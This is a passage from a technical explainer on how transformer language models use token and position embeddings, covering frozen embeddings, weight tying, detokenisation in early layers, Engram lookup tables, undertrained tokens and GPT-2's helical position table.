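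Bochkov's first study on the subject, *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), built each token's input vector from a picture of its characters. He drew the token in a standard font, resized the drawing to 32 by 32 pixels, and turned the pixels into a list of 1,024 numbers. He then re-expressed the lists along their main directions of variation and scaled every vector to length one. These vectors stayed frozen while the rest of the network trained on about 9 billion tokens. On MMLU, a model with frozen vectors for English and Russian scored 22.29%, and its counterpart with a trained embedding table scored 11.37%.

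Bochkov attributed the difference to "representational interference". On this account, a trained embedding table has to tell tokens apart and also place similar ones together, and these aims conflict. Freezing the table would then let the layers process only meaning.

The evidence for this is weak because both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. A model that always chose one of the four options would be unlikely to score as low as 11%, so the score probably reflects something other than knowledge, such as how often the model produced a valid answer. The study also tested frozen models that used the vocabulary of Mistral Nemo, an existing language model. They scored between 4 and 16% on the subjects listed, mostly below the trained-table model that was supposed to suffer from interference.

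The 2026 experiment at 1.7 billion parameters counts against the claim more directly. Its models were level on MMLU, and the learned table did better on the tests where scores were well above chance. The supposed conflict is also doubtful in principle, because a space with a thousand dimensions has room for rows that are close together and still distinct, so "Run" and "run" can be near neighbours without a model confusing them.

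The choice of tokeniser may explain why freezing the embeddings did so little harm in the small models. Bochkov's own tokenisers split English into pieces of about two characters on average, while GPT-2's pieces average about four. A table of letters and short fragments has less word meaning to store, so a model loses less when the table is frozen. The half-billion-parameter study used a tokeniser of similar design, and the 1.7-billion-parameter study used the standard one from SmolLM2. But model size, data and length of training also differed between the studies, so this explanation remains untested.

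The 2025 study also included a model with frozen pictures of random noise, which learned 5 to 10 times more slowly. Random pictures identify tokens just as well as pictures of letters do, so identification can't be the whole benefit of the letter pictures. They probably helped because tokens with letters in common got similar vectors, which gave the model information about spelling. *Full Glyph Images Beat Token Embeddings* (2026) reports that images of characters outperformed token embeddings for Chinese, but that the advantage did not carry over directly to English. The study suggests that the difference comes from the even density of Chinese characters and the components they share.

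### What a trained table can do alone

Zhong and Andreas (2024) ran the reverse experiment in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They left the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer transformer at their random starting values and trained only the token vectors, the position vectors and the output matrix. With 1,024 numbers per vector, the model reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: addition modulo 199, finding the value that had followed a given marker, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether brackets balance. With 16 numbers per vector, accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%.

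Zhong and Andreas suggest that a wide random network already computes many things, each on a different small subspace of its activations, and that training the embeddings moves the input into a subspace where the random layers happen to compute the right answer. When they also froze the output matrix, the model still solved every task except modular addition, where it got only 1.2% of new sums right. When they trained only the output matrix, the model didn't come close to perfect accuracy on any task. Freezing the position vectors cut accuracy on ten-digit addition to 48.5%.

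For modular addition, the trained number vectors formed circles, much as they do in fully trained models. A circle in an embedding table is therefore not evidence that the layers above it have learned anything.

But training only the embeddings is not enough for some tasks. On a test of memorising arbitrary associations, the random network with trained embeddings got 4.5% right, while a fully trained network got 80.5%. When its embeddings were trained on simple children's stories, the random network wrote text that was grammatical but largely nonsensical.

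Both experiments suggest that the task alone does not determine where a network stores information about a token. If either the table or the layers are fixed, training the other can partly make up for it. The experiments also measure different kinds of importance. Nikolay Bogoychev's *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020), an earlier study of freezing parts of transformers, calls a component essential if training it alone, with the others random, gives high performance. By that standard, the vocabulary matrices and position vectors together are essential for Zhong and Andreas's four tasks. Bochkov tested whether a model could still learn language without a trained input table, and it could. A component can easily be essential in Bogoychev's sense even if a model can learn without training it.

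### When one table serves input and output

Bochkov could freeze the input matrix and still train the output matrix because his models kept the two separate. Weight tying uses one matrix for both, so its rows must also serve for prediction. GPT-2, the subject of much interpretability research, uses tying. According to Shravan, so do Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 don't.

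A row needs different properties in the two roles. As an input, the row for "April" should be useful to the first layers. As an output, it should have a large dot product with the final hidden state wherever "April" is likely to come next.

Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, worked out how training changes the rows in each role. Let h be the final hidden state and p(k) the probability that the model gives to token k. The gradient of the loss for output row k is

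(p(k) − 1) h if k is the correct next token, and p(k) h if it is not

Every output row therefore gets a learning signal at every step, whereas an input row gets one only when its token occurs. A tied table adds the two signals together, so most rows at most steps get their signal only from the output role. Press and Wolf's results with the recurrent networks of the time support this. Word similarities in the tied table had a correlation of 0.77 with those in an untied output matrix, but only 0.45 with those in an untied input table. Tying also lowered the perplexity of their large model from 78.4 to 74.3.

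Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, repeated the comparison on transformers, using tied and untied versions of the open model OLMo-1B. Separately trained models have unrelated axes, so the raw vectors for the same token had a cosine similarity near zero. The team therefore fitted the best linear map from one table to the other before comparing them. The tied table then had an average similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input table.

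Nearest neighbours also showed the tied table to be more like the untied output matrix than the untied input table. In the OLMo pair, a token's ten nearest neighbours in the tied table overlapped by 73% with those in the untied output matrix and by 50% with those in the untied input table. In the Qwen3 family the overlaps were 71% and 37%. Between GPT-Neo and Pythia they were nearly equal, at 41% and 37%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of tying, because the two OLMo models saw different versions of the training data and the two Qwen3 models differed in size.

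Lopardo and colleagues used the tuned lens to test whether this affects the early layers. This method trains a linear translator for each layer, applies the model's unembedding to the translated vector, and measures how far the resulting prediction is from the model's final one. At the input, the mismatch was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo and 7.0 in the untied one. The gap narrowed over the following layers, and the other two pairs of models showed the same pattern.

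Lopardo and colleagues infer that the first layers of a tied model contribute less to the result, which is more than their measurement shows. Before any attention, the residual stream contains nothing about earlier tokens, so the lens at that point only tests how well a linear map can predict the next token from the current one. An embedding row could do badly on this test and still be a good input for a non-linear layer. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may compensate.

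They attribute the bias to the size of the gradients. During the first 1,000 steps of training a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient on the shared table came from the output side. To test whether this caused the resemblance, they trained another model with the input-side gradient multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, when all similarities were still low, the table's similarity to the untied input table had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369.

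Both numbers moved in the predicted direction, but only slightly, and there was one run per setting. If the input side supplies 30% of the signal, a fivefold increase should raise its share to about two-thirds, yet the table still looked much more like an output matrix. The overall balance of gradients therefore seems to be only part of the cause. Press and Wolf's analysis suggests another part, which is that a token missing from the current batch of text has an input gradient of zero, so multiplying it by five has no effect.

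Tying appears to do little harm in practice, though the effect depends on model size. In *onóna* (2026), untying raised the loss of a 142-million-parameter model by only 0.009 nats. When Lopardo and colleagues rebalanced the gradients, their model's perplexity rose from 35.7 to 36.6, and results on other tests were mixed. They recommend separate matrices for large models, where a second matrix adds relatively few parameters. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) proposes a compromise in which both matrices come from one shared store, with a learned transformation on the input side and its inverse on the output side.

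Tying makes it unclear whether a structure visible in the table serves the input or the output. After 10,000 steps, the rows of the untied OLMo's input table all had about the same length, whatever the token's frequency. In its output matrix, and in the tied table, row length rose with frequency and then fell again for the most common tokens. Someone who saw this pattern in a tied model might think it gives the first layers information about how common a word is, when it probably arose from the table's role in prediction. The periodic waves in GPT-2-XL's number rows are similarly ambiguous, since they could help the model score the digits of an answer as well as read the digits of a question.

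To separate the two roles, a researcher could copy the tied matrix, use one copy to look up inputs and the other to compute logits, and remove the waves from the input copy only. If the model's arithmetic got worse, the waves would have to matter at the input.

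## From a token's vector to the first layers and the output

A token's row in the embedding table is the first term in the residual stream and stays in the sum up to the unembedding, so part of every prediction comes directly from the table. The attention and MLP layers contribute the rest by combining the row with information about neighbouring tokens.

### The direct path

Take a model with no attention, MLPs or normalisation. The network copies out the row e_t for the current token t and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. If u_k is the row of W_U for token k, the score for k as the next token is

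logit(k | t) = u_k · e_t

Elhage and colleagues write this model as the product W_U W_E, with each token's vector as a column of W_E. The product has one entry for each pair of current and next tokens. The formula uses no other part of the text, so the model can at best learn bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another. Training pushes the logit for next token k after current token t towards log P(k | t), up to a constant that the softmax cancels. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion pairs, far more than the number of weights in the two matrices, so the model can only approximate these statistics.

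A vocabulary of three tokens with two numbers per vector is enough to show this (all values are invented):

| Token | Input vector e | Output vector u |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barack | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Obama | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| spoke | (−1, −1) | (1, 2) |

After "Barack", the logit for "Obama" is 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3. The full set of predictions is:

| Current token | Logits for Barack, Obama, spoke | Probabilities |
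| --- | --- | --- |
| Barack | 0, 3, 1 | 0.04, 0.84, 0.11 |
| Obama | 0, 0, 2 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 |
| spoke | 0, −3, −3 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 |

After "spoke", this model gives "Barack" a probability of 0.91 whether the text so far is "Barack spoke" or "Obama spoke".

In a deeper model, the same product, W_U W_E, is one term in the logits. Elhage and colleagues found that this direct path often helps predict pairs that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Other parts of the model predict some of the same pairs, so W_U W_E in a large model is no longer a table of bigram statistics.

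### Adding one attention layer

With one attention layer and still no MLP, the score for token k at position i becomes

logit_i(k) = u_k · e_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · u_k · (W_O^h W_V^h e_j)

where e_i is the row of the token at position i and A^h_ij is the weight that head h gives to position j. Each head adds an effect from each earlier token, scaled by its attention weight. That effect involves three tokens: the earlier one, the current one and the possible next one. Elhage and colleagues call such a pattern a skip-trigram.

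Suppose a head at "spoke" attends entirely to "Obama", and its output-value weights turn the row for "Obama" into (1, 0). The head then adds 0, 3 and 1 to the three logits, making them 0, 0 and −2. The probability of "Obama" rises from 0.05 to 0.47, so a name that has already appeared becomes much more likely to appear again. Such copying is common. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did a significant amount of it, by a summary measure they regard as imperfect.

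The formula also explains some of the model's mistakes. What a head copies from "keep" can't depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at". A head that raises the logit for "mind" after "keep … in" and for "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the logit for "bay" after "keep … in". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights.

Even here, the weights don't fully explain the output. The softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the tokens the head can attend to, and position adds further terms to the scores. Elhage and colleagues get around the softmax by recording a model's attention weights and holding them fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

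Real models also have normalisation and MLPs. If the layers raised the divisor in the final normalisation from 1 to 4, the direct path's lead for "Obama" over "spoke" after "Barack" would shrink from 2 to 0.5, even though W_U W_E had not changed. An MLP is a bigger obstacle because you can't generally find its output by adding its responses to each input separately. If a ReLU unit receives 2 from the token's row and −3 from an attention head, the total is −1 and it outputs 0. Given each input alone, it would output 2 and 0, so no fixed share of its output can be attributed to the token. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the models they analysed and call this a major weakness of their work.

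### The first MLP as part of the embedding

GPT-2 uses weight tying, so u_k and e_k are the same vector and the direct path gives a score of e_k · e_t. Unlike real text, this score is symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". With the input vectors above, both get 0. A token's score for itself is the squared length of its row, so the most likely next token after "Barack" is "Barack", even though most words rarely follow themselves in real text.

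The first MLP can correct this. Suppose it adds (−1, 3) to the row for "Barack" and (−2, −2) to the row for "Obama", giving (0, 3) and (−2, −1). "Obama" now gets a score of 3 after "Barack", while "Barack" gets −2 after "Obama".

Before the first MLP, the residual stream holds little besides the current token, so the MLP's output depends mostly on which token it is. Researchers studying GPT-2 therefore often run each vocabulary entry through this MLP and use e_t + MLP_0(e_t) as an extended embedding. They compare the weights of later heads with these extended embeddings instead of the original ones. This is an approximation, because the MLP also receives position information and the first attention layer's output.

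Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 framework, has reported that removing the first MLP's output from GPT-2 small severely harms its performance on almost any task. He suggests that later layers mostly read the current token from that output. The damage alone doesn't prove this, because later layers were trained on a residual stream that includes the first MLP's output, so removing that output would disrupt them whatever its role.

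In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) report firmer evidence from Llama 2 7B. They split single-token words in two and measured how similar the model's late hidden state was to the one for the intact word. Zeroing the second layer's MLP output lowered the average similarity from 0.95 to 0.78, and zeroing the first layer's lowered it about as much. From the fifth layer on, removing an MLP had almost no effect. Patching also showed that the first layer had not yet moved usable information from the first half of the word to the second, which supports treating that layer's output as a function of the current token. Llama 2 7B doesn't use weight tying, so the need to break the symmetry can't be the only reason a model uses its first MLP this way.

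### How early layers join word pieces

Many words have no row of their own in the embedding matrix. Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has much to do with the word's meaning. Because of the causal mask, only the last piece can attend to all the others, so researchers look for a representation of the whole word there.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether hidden states differ between words and nonsense. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" in place. A classifier compared each last-token state in Llama 2 7B with its four nearest neighbours. It was 89% accurate at layer 13, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 61% accurate on the second-to-last token of longer words. The difference suggests that the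 hidden state changes in some way when a word is complete, but the classifier might be detecting familiar combinations of tokens rather than words.

A more informative experiment used words that have their own row in the input embedding table. The researchers split each word, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", ran the model, and searched the table for the row closest to the hidden state at the last piece. By layer 15, that row was the original word's for more than 80% of the words. When they introduced typing errors instead, the figure was about 40%.

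To test words that have no row of their own in the embedding matrix, Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the word's last token. They then prompted the model to repeat a word and inserted this state into the prompt as an input vector. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state worked. The successes show that the model can use a single vector for a multi-token word as if it were one token's embedding, even though it never received such a vector as input during training.

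The team also converted these states into new rows for the embedding table, using linear maps and a short training run that left the layers unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model with the new rows predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original model and 47.3% for a model whose new rows were averages of the pieces' rows.

To find what produces the joined representation, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that pointed towards the row for the whole word. Removing these outputs, which came from about 5% of the layers, reduced the share of words they could recover from the hidden state from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had little effect. Much of this result follows from the design, since the team deleted the outputs that resembled the word's row and then checked whether the hidden state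 resembled that row.

Their test of factual questions avoids the problem. When they split a country's name in two and asked for its capital, the model answered 88% of the questions correctly. Removing the outputs that pointed to the country's name reduced this to 41%, while removing random outputs reduced it to 74%. The model therefore uses the joined representation to answer.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a possible by-product of the same process. They trained linear probes to predict the token at a position, and its neighbours, from the hidden state at that position. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes quickly lost the ability to recover the preceding tokens and even the current one. The same happened at the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia, but not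 at other tokens.

"Erasure" may be too strong a word for this, because a probe can fail either when a layer has cancelled the token's row or when the information has moved to directions the probe wasn't trained on.

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ_t Σ_i ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here q is the last position, t runs over the sequence, and i is −2 or −1. The term δ(t, i) is the drop in the probe's probability for the correct token at position t + i from layer 1 to layer 9. It is added if that token belongs to the sequence and subtracted if it lies outside, so the score is high when the probability drops for tokens within the sequence but not for those before it.

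In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names, but it missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in those articles. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the sequences it found were words or names. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model treats a sequence as a unit, and a low score is almost no evidence that it doesn't.

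### Which parts do the joining

Busigin and Pinter used pairs of split words to separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP. "Poor" split into "po" and "or" has a similarity of 0.91 to the intact word, while "error" split into "err" and "or" reaches only 0.48. Both end in "or", so the difference must come from the first piece, which can affect "or" only through attention. They copied the attention output at "or" from the run on "poor" into the run on "error" and measured how far the late hidden state moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output moved it 53% of the way, more than copying the output of any other single component. In ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same change moved it only about 6% of the way.

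In other pairs, such as "folder" and "food", the first piece was the same and the second differed. Patching the second layer's attention output closed 1% of the gap, but patching its MLP output closed 53%. So attention carries over the identity of the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second.

This seems to place the joining much earlier than Kaplan and colleagues do because the two studies measure different things. Patching shows when the residual stream contains enough for the remaining layers to reconstruct the word. Comparing a hidden state with the input table shows when that state resembles the word's row in the table, which can happen later.

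The studies also disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving the word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter concluded that it can't be discrete retrieval, because the similarity changed smoothly when they multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4. But scaling a vector from a lookup table would also change the later layers' results smoothly, so their experiment doesn't rule out retrieval. Varying the MLP's input and checking for jumps in its output would be a better test.

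Words split into more tokens take more layers. In Llama 2 7B, 80% of the gap was closed by the third layer for two-token words and by the seventh for six-token words. The middle tokens passed information along. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models, but models with rotary encoding needed one to five layers, while those with learned position vectors needed five to ten. They suggest that rotary encoding lets an attention head find the preceding token more directly. This is plausible but untested, because they compared existing models that also differ in other ways.

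The model sometimes fails to join the pieces of a split word. When "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", Llama 2 7B predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". When it was split into "ad" and "vanced", the predictions were almost the same as for the intact word. All these results are for artificially split words, because the method needs an intact version for comparison. It is still unknown whether rare names and technical terms, which are always in pieces, go through the same steps.

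### Looking up sequences instead of rebuilding them

If early layers keep rebuilding the same names and phrases, a table could store the results. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University built such a table, called Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). They cite an earlier analysis of a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales". When the model reached "Wales", its first layers represented only the country, and a representation of Diana emerged at layer 6.

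At each position, Engram merges variants such as "Apple" and " apple", then looks up the last two tokens and the last three. There are far too many possible sequences for each to have its own row, so a hash function (a fixed rule that turns any input into a number) assigns each sequence a row number. Unrelated sequences can share a row, but two sequences are unlikely to do so under eight different hash functions. Engram therefore uses eight for each length, each with its own table, and joins the retrieved rows into one vector.

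The retrieved vector gives a key k and a value v, and a gate determines how much of the value enters the residual stream:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

where h is the current hidden state, d is its length, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network normalises h and k first, and then adds αv, with a small correction from neighbouring positions. The gate lets context reduce the effect of a row that doesn't fit.

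Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLPs and use only a few for each token. Both had 26.7 billion parameters and used the same computation per token, but one had Engram tables in place of 17 of the 72 selectable MLPs in each layer. That model had a lower loss (1.622 versus 1.634) and higher accuracy on MMLU (60.4% versus 57.4%) and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.9% versus 50.9%).

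The team argues that reasoning improved because Engram frees the early layers from rebuilding familiar sequences. When they applied the unembedding to intermediate hidden states, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final prediction in the Engram model than in the comparison model. They also compared the two models' hidden states at the ends of names, using a measure of similarity between sets of vectors. Layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the comparison model.

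These measurements don't fully support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that Engram is functionally equivalent to extra depth. Similar hidden states don't show that the early layers have stopped joining tokens or started doing something else. Applying Busigin and Pinter's patching to both models would test this more directly.

The table's best position is consistent with the explanation. In a 12-layer model, a single Engram module worked best at layer 2, where it lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770. It did worse at layer 1, where the gate has little context, and its benefit shrank in deeper layers.

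With the tables switched off, the trained model kept 81 to 93% of its performance on reading comprehension but only 29 to 44% on factual questions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, found the same in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has Engram tables in two layers. Setting these tables to zero reduced the model's accuracy on PopQA, a test about obscure people and works, from 52.4% to 15.6%. Its answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

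These ablations show where the models store facts, but they don't measure how many facts the tables add. On PopQA, Cheng and colleagues' model scored 19.4% with Engram, while the equally large model without it scored 19.2%. A model without the tables evidently stores much of the same knowledge in its other weights.

The gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are largest where joining tokens matters most. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", Chen and colleagues recorded a gate of 0.035 at "The" and gates between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". When they compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model's answer changed from Anthony Burgess to Ellen Gilchrist.

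Such tables don't help every network. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a similar memory whose gates closed almost completely during training. The report attributes this to the models' first layers, which already combine up to four neighbouring tokens, and the released versions leave the memory out. In *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), a module that looked up single tokens, for which the ordinary embedding table already provides vectors, brought little benefit, so the gains seem to depend on storing sequences.

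### Undertrained tokens

Undertrained tokens are the clearest case in which odd outputs trace back to a single row, whereas with joined words and Engram the output depends on many weights at once. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins noticed strange tokens near the average of all rows while grouping the rows of GPT embedding tables. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat such tokens, the models often gave an unrelated word or avoided the request. A typical answer for " SolidGoldMagikarp" was "distribute".

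The likely cause is that the tokeniser's vocabulary and the model were built from different text. A string gets its own token if it is common in the text used to build the vocabulary. If the model's training text hardly contains that string, training barely adjusts the token's embedding row.

An unseen token's embedding row depends on weight tying. If the input and output matrices are separate, the token's input row stays at its random starting point or shrinks under weight decay, a standard part of training that steadily reduces weights. If they are tied, updates from the output side always lower the score of a token that is never the correct answer, so the rows of all unseen tokens move in much the same direction and end up close together.

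Sander Land and Max Bartolo used both patterns in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) to find undertrained tokens from the weights. They looked for unusually short input rows in models with separate matrices, and for rows close to those of known unused tokens in tied models. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious tokens, about 2% of the vocabulary, and counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Many candidates passed the repetition test, so an unusual row is a good reason to test a token but doesn't prove that it is undertrained.

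A model can fail to repeat a token because of the token's input row, its output vector, or both, since it has to read the token and then write it. An undertrained token usually has a poor output vector as well as a poor input row. A researcher could test the input row separately by replacing it with a common word's, leaving the output vector unchanged, and asking a question that doesn't require the model to write the token. If the answer becomes normal, the fault was in the input row.

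Newer vocabularies have the same problem. Land and Bartolo confirmed that many open models, including Llama 3, have undertrained tokens. In May 2024, *MIT Technology Review* reported that many of the longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary were phrases from spam and pornography sites, and that the model often misunderstood them.

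## How learned position vectors work in GPT-2

GPT-2 dates from 2019, before most language models switched to rotary encoding, but researchers still study it because its position table is easy to inspect. In GPT-2 small, the table has 1,024 rows of 768 numbers, one row for each position in the longest text the model accepts. Apart from the causal mask, this table is the model's only source of information about word order.

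GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads. Researchers number layers, heads and positions from zero, so head 4.11 is the last head in the fifth layer, and position 0 is the start of the text.

### Four terms in one attention score

Let e_i be the embedding of the token at position i and p_i the position vector there, so that the first layer receives e_i + p_i. Write M = W_Qᵀ W_K for a head's query-key weights. Leaving aside normalisation and the division by √d_head, the score that position i gives to position j is

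(e_i + p_i)ᵀ M (e_j + p_j) = e_iᵀ M e_j + e_iᵀ M p_j + p_iᵀ M e_j + p_iᵀ M p_j

The first term depends only on the two tokens, the last only on the two positions, and each middle term on one token and one position.

Take the text "Peter met Michael Jackson" and vectors of two numbers, the first for the token and the second for the position (all values are invented). The token vectors are (3, 0), (0, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0), the position vectors are (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), and M has the rows (−1, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.5). From "Jackson", the scores are:

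| Attended token | Token–token | Token–position | Position–token | Position–position | Total | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peter | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.10 |
| met | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
| Michael | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| Jackson | −1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.09 |

With the token–token term alone, "Peter" would get a weight of 0.70 and "Michael" 0.26. The position–position term moves most of the attention to the nearer name.

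The names come from *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, in which Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) computed the token–token term in GPT-2 small for every token in the vocabulary. In head 0.7, " Peter" scores higher with " Jackson" than any other token, and " Michael" comes third. Without position, the head would often join the wrong first name to the surname.

The exact formula for GPT-2 has two more terms, because every query includes a learned constant, or bias. If c is the product of this bias and the key weights, and σ_i is the spread by which normalisation divides the vector at position i, then

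s_ij = (the four terms) / (σ_i σ_j) + (c · e_j + c · p_j) / σ_j

The last two terms give some tokens and some positions a higher score regardless of the current token. Keys have a bias too, but it adds the same amount to all the scores from a given position, so the softmax cancels it.

Both purely positional terms favour nearby tokens. The bias term c · p_j rises steadily with j over nearly the whole table, and since the mask hides later positions, it is largest for the most recent tokens. The position–position term oscillates as j changes, with high values near the current position. When Kamoda and colleagues applied a softmax to the sum of the two terms, nearly all the weight fell on the last few tokens, despite the second term's more distant peaks.

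They derived this prediction from the weights alone, then checked it on web text. At position 500, the average attention of head 0.7 largely matched the predicted pattern. Head 0.1 deviated from the prediction because its token–token term, which is highest for copies of the current token, outweighs its positional terms.

The team also removed each term from the scores in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. Removing either of the two mixed terms changed the weights little. Removing the token bias c · e_j, which favours rare tokens in head 0.7, changed them a good deal. This test does not measure each term's effect on the model's predictions.

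Reading one term of an attention score in isolation can mislead. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) shows this for a small transformer that checks whether logical formulas can be true. In the first layer, the positional term raised attention to the positions of opening brackets, but another term lowered attention to brackets, and the net effect was attention to the first variable after the bracket.

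*Positional kernels of attention heads* applies the same idea to all twelve heads of the first layer. A head's positional kernel is the attention pattern it would have if every token in the text were identical, so that only position could affect where it attends. A real attention weight is roughly the kernel's value multiplied by a factor for content, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. Heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 have kernels concentrated on about the last five tokens. Heads 0.5 and 0.11 have nearly flat kernels, and the kernels of the other seven fade slowly with distance. Each kernel keeps nearly the same shape as the current position changes, so these heads respond to something close to relative distance, even though GPT-2's table of position vectors has one entry per absolute position.

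*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* describes the three local heads as detectors of familiar token sequences. Kamoda and colleagues' measurements support this best for head 0.7. The team tested how well each head's token–token scores identify token pairs that are common in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 0.7 scored 0.88, but heads 0.3 and 0.4 scored only 0.63 and 0.69, while head 0.11, which has a nearly flat kernel, scored 0.81. So a head that attends to nearby tokens doesn't necessarily match the parts of words and names.

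### What the table looks like

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied it to the position table of GPT-2 small and found that three directions capture about 90% of the variation. Plotted in those three dimensions, the rows form a helix that runs from the earliest positions to the latest.

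Yedidia plotted the position vectors of nine GPT-2 models, four trained by OpenAI and five by Stanford researchers. They formed a clear helix in every model except OpenAI's largest, GPT-2 XL. The Stanford helices were more irregular and had more loops, so training doesn't always produce the same curve. In OpenAI's models, the first hundred or so position vectors also spread out in directions in which the later ones hardly vary, which sets early positions further apart. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) reports that the helix was still visible in GPT-2's middle layers after averaging over many texts, and that it extended over more than three dimensions.

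Position tables in other models are also low-dimensional. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, analysed twelve versions of BERT and ALBERT, which read text in both directions. The ten strongest components captured 53 to 65% of the variation among BERT's position vectors and 68 to nearly 100% among ALBERT's, but never more than 23% among word vectors. The position components came in pairs that resembled a sine and a cosine. In one ALBERT model, the main waves completed 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions. Wennberg and Henter examined only the weights, not how attention uses these waves.

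The length of the rows matters because of normalisation. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, plotted it for three sizes of GPT-2 and found only moderate variation after the first hundred positions. If token and position vectors are at right angles, the length of their sum is

|e + p| = √(|e|² + |p|²)

Suppose that a token vector has length 4 and every position vector has length 3 and is perpendicular to it (invented values). Their sum has length 5, so after normalisation the token's part has length 4/5 = 0.80 at every position. If one position vector had length 6 instead, the token's part would be 0.55 there. Position vectors of constant length therefore keep a token's contribution the same wherever it occurs. Gibson suggests that this favours stable lengths during training.

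Token and position vectors in GPT-2 are nearly orthogonal. Gibson found no token vector and position vector with a cosine similarity above 0.15, and the highest value belonged to a glitch token. But these low similarities are weak evidence that training separated the two sets of vectors, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04.

The directions that each table uses provide better evidence. Yedidia plotted both sets of vectors in the helix's three dimensions and found that the token vectors mostly lie outside them. More generally, the directions in which the position table varies most are largely those in which the token table varies least. The main position directions use only about 40 of the 768 entries, so adding the two vectors comes fairly close to storing them side by side. The first layer's query and key weights respond strongly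 to the leading position directions, while the first MLP's weights hardly respond to them. This fits the common practice of treating the first MLP's output as a function of the current token.

The first and last rows of the table are exceptions. Kamoda and colleagues found that row 1,023 is unusually short and probably undertrained. No later position can attend to it, and the model never had to predict a 1,025th token. The row for position 0 is unusually long. GPT-2's heads often attend to the first position when they have little to copy from elsewhere, a pattern called an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces this partly to the query bias. In layers 4 to 11, the positional part of the key at position 0 points in much the same direction as the bias, while the positional parts of the other keys tend to point away from it.

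### Why a helix might suit attention

Many patterns in text depend on how far apart two tokens are. For instance, a head that joins word pieces needs a rule such as "attend to the token k places back" that works at both position 20 and position 900. Commenters on Yedidia's findings suggested that a helix makes such rules easy to express.

A circle, which is a helix seen from one end, is enough to show how. Put position i at angle ωi on a circle of radius r, so that moving k places back always means turning by the same angle, kω. If the head's weights turn the current position vector back by that angle, its score with position j is

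r² cos(ω(i − k − j))

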